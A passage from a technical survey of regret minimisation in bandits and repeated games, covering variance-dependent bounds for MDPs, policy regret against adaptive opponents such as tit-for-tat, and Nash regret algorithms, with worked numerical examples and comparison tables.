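The rate $\ln T/\Delta$ does not depend on how noisy the losses are, although the learner needs fewer plays to tell two arms apart when the losses vary little. A 2022 bandit algorithm by Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda combines variance-dependent bounds with robustness to adversaries. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) extends this combination to Markov decision processes, where each action also affects the learner's next state.

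In this setting, the learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. There are $S$ states with $A$ actions in each, and the learner sees only the losses along the path it takes. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, a rule that specifies an action for each state. The learner knows the probabilities of moving between states but not the losses. An ordinary bandit problem is the special case with one state and one step.

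The algorithm again uses predicted losses and the log-barrier, and adjusts its learning rates without knowing the opponent's type or any of the measures in advance. Against an adversary, its regret is of order $\sqrt{SA\,M}$ up to logarithms, where $M$ is the smallest of these:

- the best policy's total loss
- $HT$ minus that loss
- a second-order measure of how much the losses fluctuate
- the first-order path length

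Against a stochastic opponent, the regret is of order $U=\sum H^2\log T/\Delta(s,a)$, where the sum is over each state $s$ and each suboptimal action $a$ in that state. A corruption budget of $C$ adds about $\sqrt{CU}$.

These guarantees hold if the learner moves its prediction a quarter of the way towards each loss it observes. If it predicts with the average of past observations instead, one factor of $H$ in the stochastic bound becomes a variance, but the path-length guarantee no longer holds. A long average removes noise better than recent observations do, but it follows a drift less well. In the running game, which has one state and one step, the variance of either arm's loss is at most 0.0675, so the stochastic bound for a million rounds falls from 69 to less than 5, ignoring constants and lower-order terms.

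Li and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for the best policy's loss and for the second-order measure. For path length $V$, the lower bound is $\sqrt{HV}$, which is smaller than the upper bound of $\sqrt{SAV}$ when there are many states and actions. They also give an algorithm that needs less computation because it updates each state separately, but its adversarial bound has an extra factor of $H$. Neither algorithm handles unknown transition probabilities, and second-order path-length bounds for these problems are still open.

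### The bounds side by side

The following table compares the bounds for two arms and a million rounds. The first four columns of numbers are $\sqrt{KL^*}$, $\sqrt{KW^*}$, $\sqrt{KP}$ and $\sqrt{KQ}$, without constants, logarithms or lower-order terms, and the last is $\ln T/\Delta$. The worst-case rate $\sqrt{KT}$ is 1,414 in every row. The two reversals use the example with arms A and B, and the change comes after 200,000 rounds. A dash means no arm is better by a fixed amount in every round, so the bound doesn't apply.

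| Opponent | Best arm's loss | Best arm's variation | Path length | Squared path length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant losses of 0.3 and 0.5 | 775 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Slow drift that reverses the order | 894 | 245 | 1.1 | below 0.01 | – |
| One reversal, no noise | 922 | 141 | 0.7 | 0.4 | – |
| One reversal, arm B pays 0 or 1 at random | 922 | 699 | 968 | 968 | – |
| Column A with probability 0.75 | 837 | 367 | 671 | 520 | 69 |
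| Best arm loses 1 in 100 random rounds, other arm flips a coin | 14 | 14 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Fair coin flips for both arms | 1,000 | 707 | 1,225 | 1,225 | – |

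## Opponents that react to the learner

A learner facing an opponent that reacts can have zero ordinary regret and still earn much less reward than it could have, because ordinary regret is calculated as if the opponent would have acted the same way had the learner played differently.

### No regret and a third of the payoff

The standard example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs for the learner:

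| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in round 1 and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, two simple learners do as follows:

| Learner | Total payoff | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 2,001 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 6,000 | 4,000 |

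Ordinary regret ranks the two learners in the wrong order. The learner that cooperates has high regret because defecting would have earned a reward of 1 against an opponent that cooperates in every round, but this opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

A good guarantee on ordinary regret even forces the learner to defect. Whatever the opponent does, the reward for cooperating is at least 0.2 lower than the reward for defecting in the same round. Exp3 guarantees a pseudo-regret of at most 167, so a learner that meets this bound can cooperate only about 835 times on average, and its total reward is at most about 2,500.

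### Policy regret

Let $x_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ be the learner's payoff in round $t$ if it has played arms $i_1,\dots,i_t$ so far. The policy regret of Arora and colleagues is

$$\max_i \sum_{t=1}^T x_t(i,\dots,i) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T x_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\right].$$

Pseudo-regret would have $x_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},i)$ in the first sum. Arora and colleagues describe this as a learner secretly playing arm $i$ while the opponent reacts to the arms $I_1,\dots,I_{t-1}$. Pseudo-regret and policy regret are the same against an oblivious adversary. Against tit-for-tat, the learner that always defects has a policy regret of about 4,000, and the one that always cooperates has none.

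Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret by making the other arms look bad. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain arm, the opponent sets every arm's reward to zero in the next round. A learner that always plays this arm has almost no regret.

### Why unlimited memory is too much

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the proof, the opponent finds the arm that the learner is most likely to play in round 1. If the learner plays it, every arm gives a reward of 0 from then on, and otherwise every arm gives a reward of 1. With two arms, the learner plays that arm first with probability at least 1/2, so its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. Its ordinary regret is zero because all the arms give the same reward in each round.

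The learner can't recover from its first move, and it had no way of knowing that the move mattered. A Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that defects forever once the learner has defected has a similar effect. If the learner defects once to explore, then from the next round on it earns at least 0.4 less per round than it would have by always cooperating.

An opponent can also exploit the weaknesses of a specific algorithm. For example, an opponent that simulates Exp3 can set each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 is about to play it. Arora and colleagues state that Exp3 then moves towards playing all $K$ arms with equal probability and loses about $1/K$ per round, while a learner that always plays the same arm, whichever arm it is, has a sublinear total loss.

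### Playing in batches

The learner can do better if the opponent's memory is bounded. An opponent has memory $m$ if the payoffs depend only on the learner's current move and its previous $m$ moves. An oblivious adversary has $m = 0$. Tit-for-tat and an environment that penalizes the learner for switching arms both have $m = 1$.

Arora and colleagues turn an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by dividing the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds:

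1. At the start of a batch, the algorithm chooses an arm.
2. The learner plays that arm in every round of the batch.
3. At the end, the algorithm receives the average payoff of the batch as if it were the payoff of a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent's memory contains only the current arm, so it behaves as if the learner had always played that arm. Almost all of the batch's average therefore reflects the reward from always playing one arm, which is what the policy regret benchmark uses. Against tit-for-tat with batches of 25, a batch of cooperation after one of defection averages 0.576, and a batch of defection after one of cooperation averages 0.232, so the algorithm can now learn that cooperating gives a higher reward.

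If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and $\tau$ is greater than $m$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over $T/\tau$ batches, multiplied by $\tau$ because each batch lasts $\tau$ rounds. The second accounts for the rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent's losses still depend on the previous batch's arm. For an algorithm with $R(J) = c\sqrt J$, the first term is $c\sqrt{T\tau}$. Longer batches raise this term and lower the second, and setting $\tau$ to about $T^{1/3}$ makes both of order $T^{2/3}$.

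With Exp3, 10,000 rounds and batches of 25, the three terms are 833, 400 and 25, which add up to about 1,260. This guarantees the learner an average total of about 4,740 against tit-for-tat, compared with at most 2,500 for Exp3 without batches. But against an oblivious adversary, batching raises Exp3's bound from 167 to about 830. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres later proved that the $T^{2/3}$ rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, even if the opponent reacts only by penalizing the learner for switching arms.

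The learner doesn't have to know $m$, but if it does, it can ignore the first $m$ payoffs of each batch. The original algorithm then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember the whole game but requires the total effect of the past on the losses to be at most of order $\sqrt T$. An opponent that adds a loss whenever the learner switches actions has a short memory but can violate this condition. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the bounded-memory approach to games with hidden states, where the opponent reacts to the learner's last $m$ policies.

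### Payoffs that depend on a summary of the past

Policy regret still compares the learner with single arms, which can be a weak benchmark. In the running game, one opponent plays B after arm 1 and A after arm 2. Against this opponent, a learner that never switches gets a reward of at most 0.4 per round, while one that alternates gets 0.7.

Maillard and Munos (2011), in *Adaptive Bandits*, give a medical example. HIV mutates and becomes resistant to whichever drug a patient is taking, so no single drug works well for long and doctors have to alternate. In their simplest version, an arm pays 1 if the learner has just switched to it and 0 if the learner is repeating it. Alternating earns $T$, and repeating one arm earns only the 1 from the first round. (They give $T/2$ for a single arm, which is its total under the payoffs that alternating produces. This is the same counterfactual problem as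 with ordinary regret.)

Their model sorts histories into $S$ classes and assumes that each arm has a fixed payoff distribution within each class. With one class, the opponent is stochastic. The classes could be defined by the learner's last $m$ moves or by the position in a repeating cycle. The opponent is thus stochastic once the learner knows the class, although its payoffs can look adversarial to a learner that ignores the class.

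If the learner knows how to sort the histories into classes, it can run a separate copy of UCB for each class. Its regret against the best arm in each class is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$ up to logarithms, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below $\sqrt{SKT}/20$. If the opponent doesn't fit the model, the learner can run copies of Exp3 instead and get a similar bound relative to the best fixed choice of arm for each class. The number of classes grows quickly. With ten arms and a memory of three moves, there are 1,000 classes, so $\sqrt{SKT}$ is 100,000 for a million rounds.

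The running game has only two classes, one for each arm the learner could have played last. The copy of UCB1 in each class learns to play the arm that was not played last, so the learner ends up alternating. The gap between the arms is 0.4 in each class, and the UCB1 regret bounds for the two classes total about 370 over 10,000 rounds.

The same method fails against tit-for-tat. Defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating whether the learner cooperated or defected in the previous round, so both copies learn to defect and the learner earns about 0.2 per round. The benchmark uses the best arm for each class the learner visits but ignores how the choice of arm affects the next class. Maillard and Munos note that a learner with a known model could treat the problem as reinforcement learning, which accounts for this effect.

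If the learner has $N$ candidate models and doesn't know which is right, it can run an algorithm for each and combine their recommendations. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ and grows only as $\sqrt{\log N}$ with the number of models. The rate is worse than $\sqrt T$ because each model's algorithm often recommends one arm but receives the payoff of another.

Maillard and Munos tested these methods in games of 500 rounds, averaged over 50 runs. One opponent gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if the learner switched arms every round and with probability 0.3 otherwise. Another rewarded switching every two rounds. The combined algorithms clearly beat UCB and Exp3 against both opponents. A model with too much memory still did well, unlike one with too little.

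### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues use a stronger benchmark for repeated games, which they call Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret. A strategy here is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history. If the learner uses strategies $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T)$, and $J(\pi)$ is its expected total payoff when the opponents respond to the resulting history, then

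$$\text{RP-Regret} = \max_{\hat\pi\in\mathcal C} J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is a set of permitted alternatives. These can react to the opponents and change over time, unlike the single arms in policy regret.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round. Each has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round, but an RP-Regret of 0.4 for the whole game. Defecting before the last round gains 0.4 immediately, but the opponent then defects in the next round. Over the two rounds, the learner earns 0.2 or 0.4 less than if it had cooperated first, depending on its second move. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond.

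If both players keep their ordinary regret sublinear, they must defect in nearly all rounds and earn about 0.2 each. Low RP-Regret allows cooperation but doesn't ensure it, because two players who always defect don't react to each other and so also have zero RP-Regret.

Liu and colleagues show that sublinear RP-Regret is impossible without three limits:

- **The alternatives can't change too fast.** Suppose the learner has to guess the side of a coin, and the opponent always picks the side the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time, but some sequence of guesses is right every time.
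- **The alternatives can't have perfect memory.** A single fixed strategy could otherwise count the rounds and make the right guess in each one.
- **The opponents can't have perfect memory.** An opponent could otherwise let the first round decide how it plays for the rest of the game.

A bound on the number of rounds the opponent remembers isn't enough for the third limit. In the proof, the opponent reacts to the learner's first move and then keeps repeating its own last move. It needs to remember only one round, yet the first round affects all the others. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner's regret is at least 0.125 per round from round 2 on. Batching doesn't help, because the payoffs depend on the learner's first move, however long ago it was.

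Liu and colleagues therefore require memory to fade. If two histories agree in their last $L$ rounds, the probabilities of any move after them may differ by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. They give three algorithms:

- One restarts at intervals and chooses strategies by optimising past payoffs with random noise added. The problem isn't convex, so this algorithm assumes access to a solver that may be too slow to exist in practice.
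- Another considers changes to one round's strategy at a time. This makes the problem linear, and the learner can solve it by gradient steps. The benchmark is weaker, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds the learner tracks.
- The last assumes that the opponents change their strategies slowly. It treats the most recent moves as the state of a Markov game and optimises how often each combination of state and move occurs. The average RP-Regret falls below $\epsilon$ once $T$ is of order $V/\epsilon^4$, where $V$ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the alternatives.

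These guarantees cover a narrower range of opponents than the Prisoner's Dilemma example suggests. Exact tit-for-tat violates the fading condition for every $\gamma$, since one move changes the probability of cooperation from 0 to 1. The gradient algorithm requires $\gamma \le 1/8$ with two players, so an opponent can copy the learner's last move at most about 53% of the time. The Markov game algorithm is less restrictive and allows a tit-for-tat player that makes occasional random mistakes. All three algorithms also use the opponents' full strategies, including what they would have done after histories that never occurred, which is far more information than bandit feedback provides.

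Liu and colleagues tested the gradient algorithm on Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation yields a reward of 1 and the safe alternative yields 0.5. They ran the algorithm for both players from 10,000 random starting points and report that it can help the players reach the cooperative outcome.

### What an informed opponent can win in a zero-sum game

An opponent that knows the learner's algorithm can also choose its moves to influence the learner's later play. It can do this without faking its payoffs, unlike the attackers who misled fitted models.

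In a zero-sum game, the learner's regret limits how much an opponent can gain by reacting to the learner. The opponent can secure the value of the game in every round. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls anything it wins beyond that the strategic surplus, and shows that this surplus can't exceed the learner's regret. The paper studies full-information learners that use follow-the-regularized-leader, the family that includes exponential weights, with a constant learning rate $\eta$.

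In matching pennies, an opponent that alternated between heads and tails beat fictitious play in every round. The same sequence also beats exponential weights, but by much less. In half the rounds, heads and tails have appeared equally often, and the learner tosses a fair coin. In the other half, one side has appeared once more than the other, so the learner plays it with probability about $1/2+\eta/4$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the opponent shows the other side. Over $T$ rounds, the opponent wins about $\eta T/8$ more than half. With the usual learning rate for 10,000 rounds, 0.024, it wins about 5,029 rounds instead of 5,000, which is within the learner's regret bound of 59.

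An opponent can also gain without changing its strategy, because the learner needs time to give up bad arms. Suppose the running game has a third arm whose reward is always 0.3, and the opponent plays each column half the time. The other two arms have an average reward of 0.5, so the learner loses an average of 0.2 relative to them whenever it plays the third arm. With exponential weights, these losses add up to $\ln(3/2)/\eta$, which is about 41 for $\eta = 0.01$ and 4 for $\eta = 0.1$.

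In general, the surplus from a fixed strategy is of order $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the number of arms that are not best responses to it, and the surplus from alternating is of order $\eta T$. Raising the learning rate $\eta$ reduces the first surplus and increases the second. The learner limits both to order $\sqrt T$ by setting $\eta$ to about $1/\sqrt T$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating works in most random games, but the surplus they guarantee is a tiny fraction of $\eta T$, less than a millionth for games with three moves per player.

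The choice of regulariser also affects how much the learner must give up to get within $\varepsilon$ of a best response. With a squared penalty, the learner stops playing a bad arm completely after a finite time, so this amount is fixed. With exponential weights, the learner only reduces the arm's probability, so the amount grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

Noise doesn't protect the learner much. A learner's information may be noisy, as when a goalkeeper relies on inaccurate scouting reports to learn where a penalty taker tends to shoot. Most learners also lower their learning rates over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that with noisy information and a falling learning rate, an opponent with a fixed strategy usually gains at most a constant, however long the game lasts. But if the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, an opponent that changes its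 strategy can still gain on the order of $\sqrt T$ under fairly general conditions.

One way to do this is to exploit how the learner breaks ties. In the running game with its original two arms, both arms give an average reward of 0.5 if the opponent mixes the columns equally, so the learner plays each arm half the time. Its safe strategy would play arm 1 only a quarter of the time. When the learner splits its plays equally, column B holds its average reward to 0.4, so the opponent can gain by playing B slightly more often. The opponent has to make this change gradually, or the learner moves to arm 2.

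### Larger losses in other games

When one player's gain isn't the other's loss, low regret no longer limits what the opponent can gain. The following game is a version of an example by Deng, Schneider and Sivan. Each cell gives the learner's payoff, then the opponent's:

| | Column X | Column Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.55, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Arm 3 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

If the opponent commits to a fixed mixed strategy and the learner responds to it, the opponent can get at most 0.5 per round. This is its Stackelberg payoff, and it comes to 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

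Suppose the opponent plays X for 5,000 rounds and Y for the rest, against a learner that always plays the arm with the highest total so far. Arm 1 leads until round 5,500. Arm 3 then leads until the end, because arm 2 doesn't catch up until then. The opponent earns 0.5 in each of the first 5,500 rounds and 1 in each of the other 4,500, for a total of 7,250. Exponential weights behave nearly the same way if the game is long enough.

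The learner's total reward is 5,000, and no single arm would have given more against the same columns, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. But in 4,500 rounds it played arm 3 when arm 2 would have given twice the reward. Swap regret accounts for such mistakes by comparing the learner's reward with what it would have received by following a fixed rule for replacing each arm it played with another. In this example, swap regret is 2,250.

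A learner with sublinear swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the opponent can then do no better than its Stackelberg strategy, and that the learner can build such an algorithm from ordinary no-regret algorithms. But low swap regret doesn't solve the problem with tit-for-tat, because a learner that always defects has no swap regret either.

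Finding an opponent's best plan against a learner can be computationally hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers learners, such as exponential weights, that rarely play an arm whose total reward is far behind another's. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find, in every game, a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's. The result concerns games that grow with the number of rounds, so it doesn't show that planning is hard in a game with three arms and two columns.

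## Securing the value of a game against any opponent

In a zero-sum game, a learner with low ordinary regret limits what a reacting opponent can win from it. The learner can also aim directly for the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. If it knows the payoff table, it can compute a strategy that secures this value without any learning. In the running game, playing arm 1 a quarter of the time earns 0.5 on average against either column. The problem is harder when the learner must estimate the table from noisy payoffs while playing an opponent who may already know it.

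### Nash regret and pure-strategy maximin regret

Let $M(i,j)$ be the average payoff of arm $i$ against column $j$, and let $v$ be the value of the game. Nash regret is

$$Tv - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T x_{I_t,t}\right].$$

*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) uses this measure for games with an unknown table. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces $v$ with $\max_i\min_j M(i,j)$, the most the learner can guarantee with a single arm, and calls the shortfall from this benchmark pure-strategy maximin regret. In the running game, arm 1 guarantees 0.2 and arm 2 guarantees 0.4, so the benchmark is 0.4 per round instead of 0.5.

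Suppose the opponent plays column A with probability 0.75 for 10,000 rounds. On average, three simple learners do as follows:

| Learner | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Nash regret | Pure-strategy maximin regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays arm 1 | 6,500 | 0 | −1,500 | −2,500 |
| Always plays arm 2 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Plays arm 1 a quarter of the time | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0 | −1,000 |

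Nash regret equals the opponent's strategic surplus, so it can't exceed the learner's ordinary regret, and Exp3's bound of 167 applies to it too.

The open question was whether Nash regret could grow like $\log T$. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves that ordinary regret can't grow that slowly in games like this one, even if the learner knows the table. Against an opponent that tosses a coin to choose its column, Nash regret is zero, but ordinary regret still grows like $\sqrt T$ because one arm usually finishes ahead by chance.

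Maiti and colleagues also argue that an opponent who maximises the learner's ordinary regret may be acting against its own interests. They show that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can force ordinary regret of order $\sqrt T$ on any low-regret learner while losing an amount proportional to $T$.

Nash regret avoids the counterfactual problem with reacting opponents, because the benchmark is a fixed number. But it suits only opponents whose interests are opposed to the learner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the value of the learner's payoff table is 0.2, so a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no Nash regret, although it could have earned 0.6.

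### Tsallis-INF when the equilibrium is pure

An equilibrium is pure if each player uses a single action, and strict if either player would do worse by changing its action alone. The running game has no pure equilibrium, but the following game has a strict one at arm 1 and column A, with a value of 0.5:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Arm 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Ito and colleagues prove that in any game with a strict pure equilibrium, Tsallis-INF has Nash regret of order $\log T$ against every opponent, including adaptive ones. The learner sees only its own payoffs and doesn't need to know that the game has such an equilibrium.

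While the opponent plays column A, the learner faces a stochastic problem with a gap of 0.2. The opponent can make arm 2 the better arm by switching to column B, but this also raises the payoff of arm 1. If the opponent plays A for 4,000 rounds and then B for 6,000, a learner that plays arm 1 throughout earns 6,200, while arm 2 would have earned 6,600. The learner's ordinary regret is 400, but it has earned 1,200 more than the value of the game over 10,000 rounds.

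The proof treats the opponent's departures from its equilibrium column as corruption. Let $C$ be the expected number of departures, $\Delta_i$ the learner's loss per round from playing arm $i$ against the equilibrium column, and $L = \sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$. The self-bounding argument limits the regret against the equilibrium arm to $aL + b\sqrt{CL}$ for constants $a$ and $b$. If each departure gives the equilibrium arm at least $\Delta_c$ more than the value, then

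$$\text{Nash regret} \le aL + b\sqrt{CL} - \Delta_c C \le \left(a + \frac{b^2}{4\Delta_c}\right)L.$$

A few departures can confuse the learner, but their effect grows only like $\sqrt C$, while the extra payoff they give the learner grows like $C$. With both gaps equal to 0.2, the proved logarithmic bound is about 23,400 for a million rounds, compared with 5,658 for Tsallis-INF's worst-case bound. The logarithmic bound becomes smaller after about 25 million rounds. Ito and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants, but they prove that a learner who sees only payoffs can't avoid a factor of order $1/(\Delta_i\Delta_c)$.

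If the game has no pure equilibrium, pure-strategy maximin regret stays below a constant for any algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. In the running game, the value exceeds the pure-strategy benchmark by 0.1 per round. Exp3's regret bound is about $1.67\sqrt T$, so its pure-strategy maximin regret is at most about $1.67\sqrt T - 0.1T$, which never exceeds about 7. This bound is easy to achieve because the benchmark is low, and it doesn't show that the learner gets close to 0.5.

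### When the opponent's moves are hidden

The $\log T$ rate can disappear if the opponent loses nothing by leaving its equilibrium column. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise, against either column. The other arm does the same against column A but always gives 0 against column B. The learner doesn't know which arm is which. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent chooses column B at random in 1% of rounds, so the arms' average rewards are 0.5 and 0.495.

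Even if the learner played the worse arm in every round, it would collect only about half a nat of evidence, so it can't reliably tell the arms apart. If it splits its plays equally between the arms, it loses about 25. The opponent can make the loss grow like $\sqrt T$ by playing B with probability $1/\sqrt T$. Ito and colleagues use this construction to prove that no learner that sees only its payoffs can guarantee a better rate in such games.

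Hidden moves are a greater problem in Markov games, where actions also change the state. According to *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), sublinear bounds on ordinary regret in these games must generally grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode. An earlier algorithm had Nash regret, rather than ordinary regret, of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes.

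### What Maximin-UCB adds

A learner that observes the opponent's column after each round can estimate the payoff table. In the last example, the opponent would play column B about 100 times, and the learner would soon detect that one arm never gives a reward in those rounds.

The opponent still decides which columns the learner sees. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how this defeats Thompson sampling, using payoffs between −1 and 1:

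| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 0 | −1 |

The unknown entry is a fixed number, and the learner starts by considering 1 and −1 equally likely. The true entry is 1, so arm 1 secures the value of 0. An opponent who knows this always plays column B, so Thompson sampling never observes the unknown entry and keeps drawing −1 for it in half the rounds. In those rounds it plays each arm with probability 1/2. It therefore plays arm 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

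An optimistic learner assumes that the unknown entry is 1 and plays arm 1. O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a version of UCB that keeps an upper confidence bound for every entry and plays the equilibrium mix of the table of these bounds. With $m$ columns, its Nash regret is of order $\sqrt{mKT\log T}$. This is no better than Exp3's bound, but the algorithm did better than Exp3 in tests on random games.

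Maximin-UCB, introduced by Ito and colleagues, uses similar confidence bounds but plays a single arm, the one whose lowest upper bound over all columns is highest. If an entry lies $\Delta$ below the pure-strategy benchmark, its upper bound falls below the benchmark after the learner has observed it about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, and the learner stops choosing that entry's arm. The total pure-strategy maximin regret is of order $\sum\log T/\Delta$, summed over the entries below the benchmark. This bound holds in every game, including those where a learner who sees only payoffs can't do better than $\sqrt T$.

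Neither algorithm always has the smaller bound. If arm 1 yields 0 against the opponent's first column and 0.01 against the second, and arm 2 yields −1 and 1, the opponent gives up only 0.01 by leaving the first column, which is its equilibrium choice. This multiplies Tsallis-INF's bound by about 100, but Maximin-UCB only has to learn that arm 2 can yield −1. If arm 1 instead yields 0 and 1, and arm 2 yields −1 and −0.01, Maximin-UCB has the larger bound because −0.01 is hard to distinguish from 0.

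In the running game, Maximin-UCB may earn only 0.4 per round. It is deterministic, so an opponent who predicts that it will play arm 2 can always answer with column A.

### Small adjustments around a mixed equilibrium

To earn 0.5 in the running game, the learner has to play arm 1 with probability very close to 1/4. If the probability is $1/4+\delta$, the learner averages $0.5+0.4\delta$ against column A and $0.5-0.4\delta$ against column B, so the opponent can exploit an error in either direction.

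After 10,000 noisy rounds, the learner's estimate of the right probability may be off by about 0.01. If it plays arm 1 with probability 0.26 for the next 10,000 rounds, it loses 40 against an opponent who always plays column B. Even if the learner updates its estimate every round, the error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt t$, so the total loss still grows like $\sqrt T$. Maiti and colleagues prove this for learners that play the equilibrium of the estimated table. They also prove $\sqrt T$ lower bounds for exponential weights and for the matrix version of UCB.

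Their own algorithm keeps the estimated table fixed for a while and reacts to the opponent's columns. In the running game, it lowers the probability of arm 1 slightly after column B and raises it slightly after column A. After $t$ rounds, the steps are of order $1/t$ and stay within a range of order $1/\sqrt t$ around the estimate. With 10,000 rounds of data and a starting probability of 0.26, steps of 0.0001 have these effects:

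- If the opponent keeps playing column B, the probability falls to 0.25 after 100 rounds. By then the learner has lost about 0.2, and further plays of B earn it more than the value.
- If the opponent alternates between B and A, the learner's losses and gains almost cancel. The difference comes to about 0.2 over 10,000 rounds.

Exponential weights takes much larger steps, of order $1/\sqrt T$, because it doesn't use an estimate of the table to narrow the search. An opponent that alternates can then gain on the order of $\sqrt T$. The method of Maiti and colleagues re-estimates the table each time the number of rounds doubles, which gives a total Nash regret of order $\log^2T$. They prove this rate for games of any size if the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole table every round, but with bandit feedback they could prove it only for games with two actions per player.

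### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the $\log^2T$ rate to every finite matrix game, as long as the learner sees the opponent's actions. The difficulty is again that the opponent chooses which column each payoff comes from. It may rarely play some columns, leaving the learner with much less information about their payoffs. In larger games, a change that corrects the learner's mix against one column can also alter its payoff against another that the learner barely knows.

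Zhang's algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, works as follows:

1. **Fill in the table.** Use the average observed payoff for each entry the learner has seen often enough, and the highest possible payoff for every other entry.
2. **Choose a reference mix.** Among the mixes that nearly secure the value of the filled-in table, pick a central one. It should use every arm that an equilibrium might need and, where possible, earn more than the value against each column. Then drop the arms with very low probabilities.
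3. **Find the columns to balance.** Some columns hold the learner to the value at every equilibrium, so a correct mix earns the same against all of them. Turn this into equations, taking the best-known columns first. Reject an equation if it might look independent of the others only because of noise.
4. **Adjust during play.** After each round, shift the mix slightly towards the arms that do well against the column the opponent has just played. Allow larger adjustments where the estimates are less certain, and ignore effects that could be zero.
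5. **Rebuild.** Repeat the first three steps whenever the number of observations of an entry reaches a threshold, which doubles each time.

In the running game, once the learner knows the table well, step 3 gives one equation, which sets the expected rewards of columns A and B equal. The learner adjusts only the probability of arm 1, as in the method of Maiti and colleagues.

The proof shows that the opponent can't profit while preventing the learner from estimating its columns. If it spreads its plays over the relevant columns, the learner soon has enough data to rebuild the table more accurately. If it favours some columns for long, the adjustments let the learner earn more than the value against them. This surplus offsets the remaining estimation errors, so the learner's regret grows by only about $\log T$ in each period between rebuilds, and there are about $\log T$ such periods.

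The resulting Nash regret is at most $C(M)\log^2(eT)$ for every $T$, where $C(M)$ depends only on the payoff table. No single constant works for all tables, because an opponent with only one column is an ordinary stochastic opponent, and regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is then unavoidable when the gaps between arms can shrink with $T$.

The constants also matter in short games. In the running game with only 10,000 rounds, the algorithm doesn't use an entry's average until it has seen the entry nearly 5,000 times. Until then it assumes every entry has the maximum payoff, so it picks each arm with equal probability. An opponent who always plays column B can hold it to 0.4 per round, for a total Nash regret of about 1,000, compared with Exp3's bound of 167.

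The following table compares the Nash regret bounds by what the learner sees, leaving out constants and, in the first row, the logarithm of $K$:

| Algorithm | Learner sees | Games covered | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | its payoff | all | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Tsallis-INF | its payoff | strict pure equilibrium | $\log T$ |
| Maximin-UCB | its payoff and the column | one arm secures the value | $\log T$ |
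| Maiti and colleagues | noisy table and the column | all | $\log^2T$ |
| Optimistic Payoff Balancing | its payoff and the column | all | $\log^2T$ |

### Limiting the loss relative to minimax play

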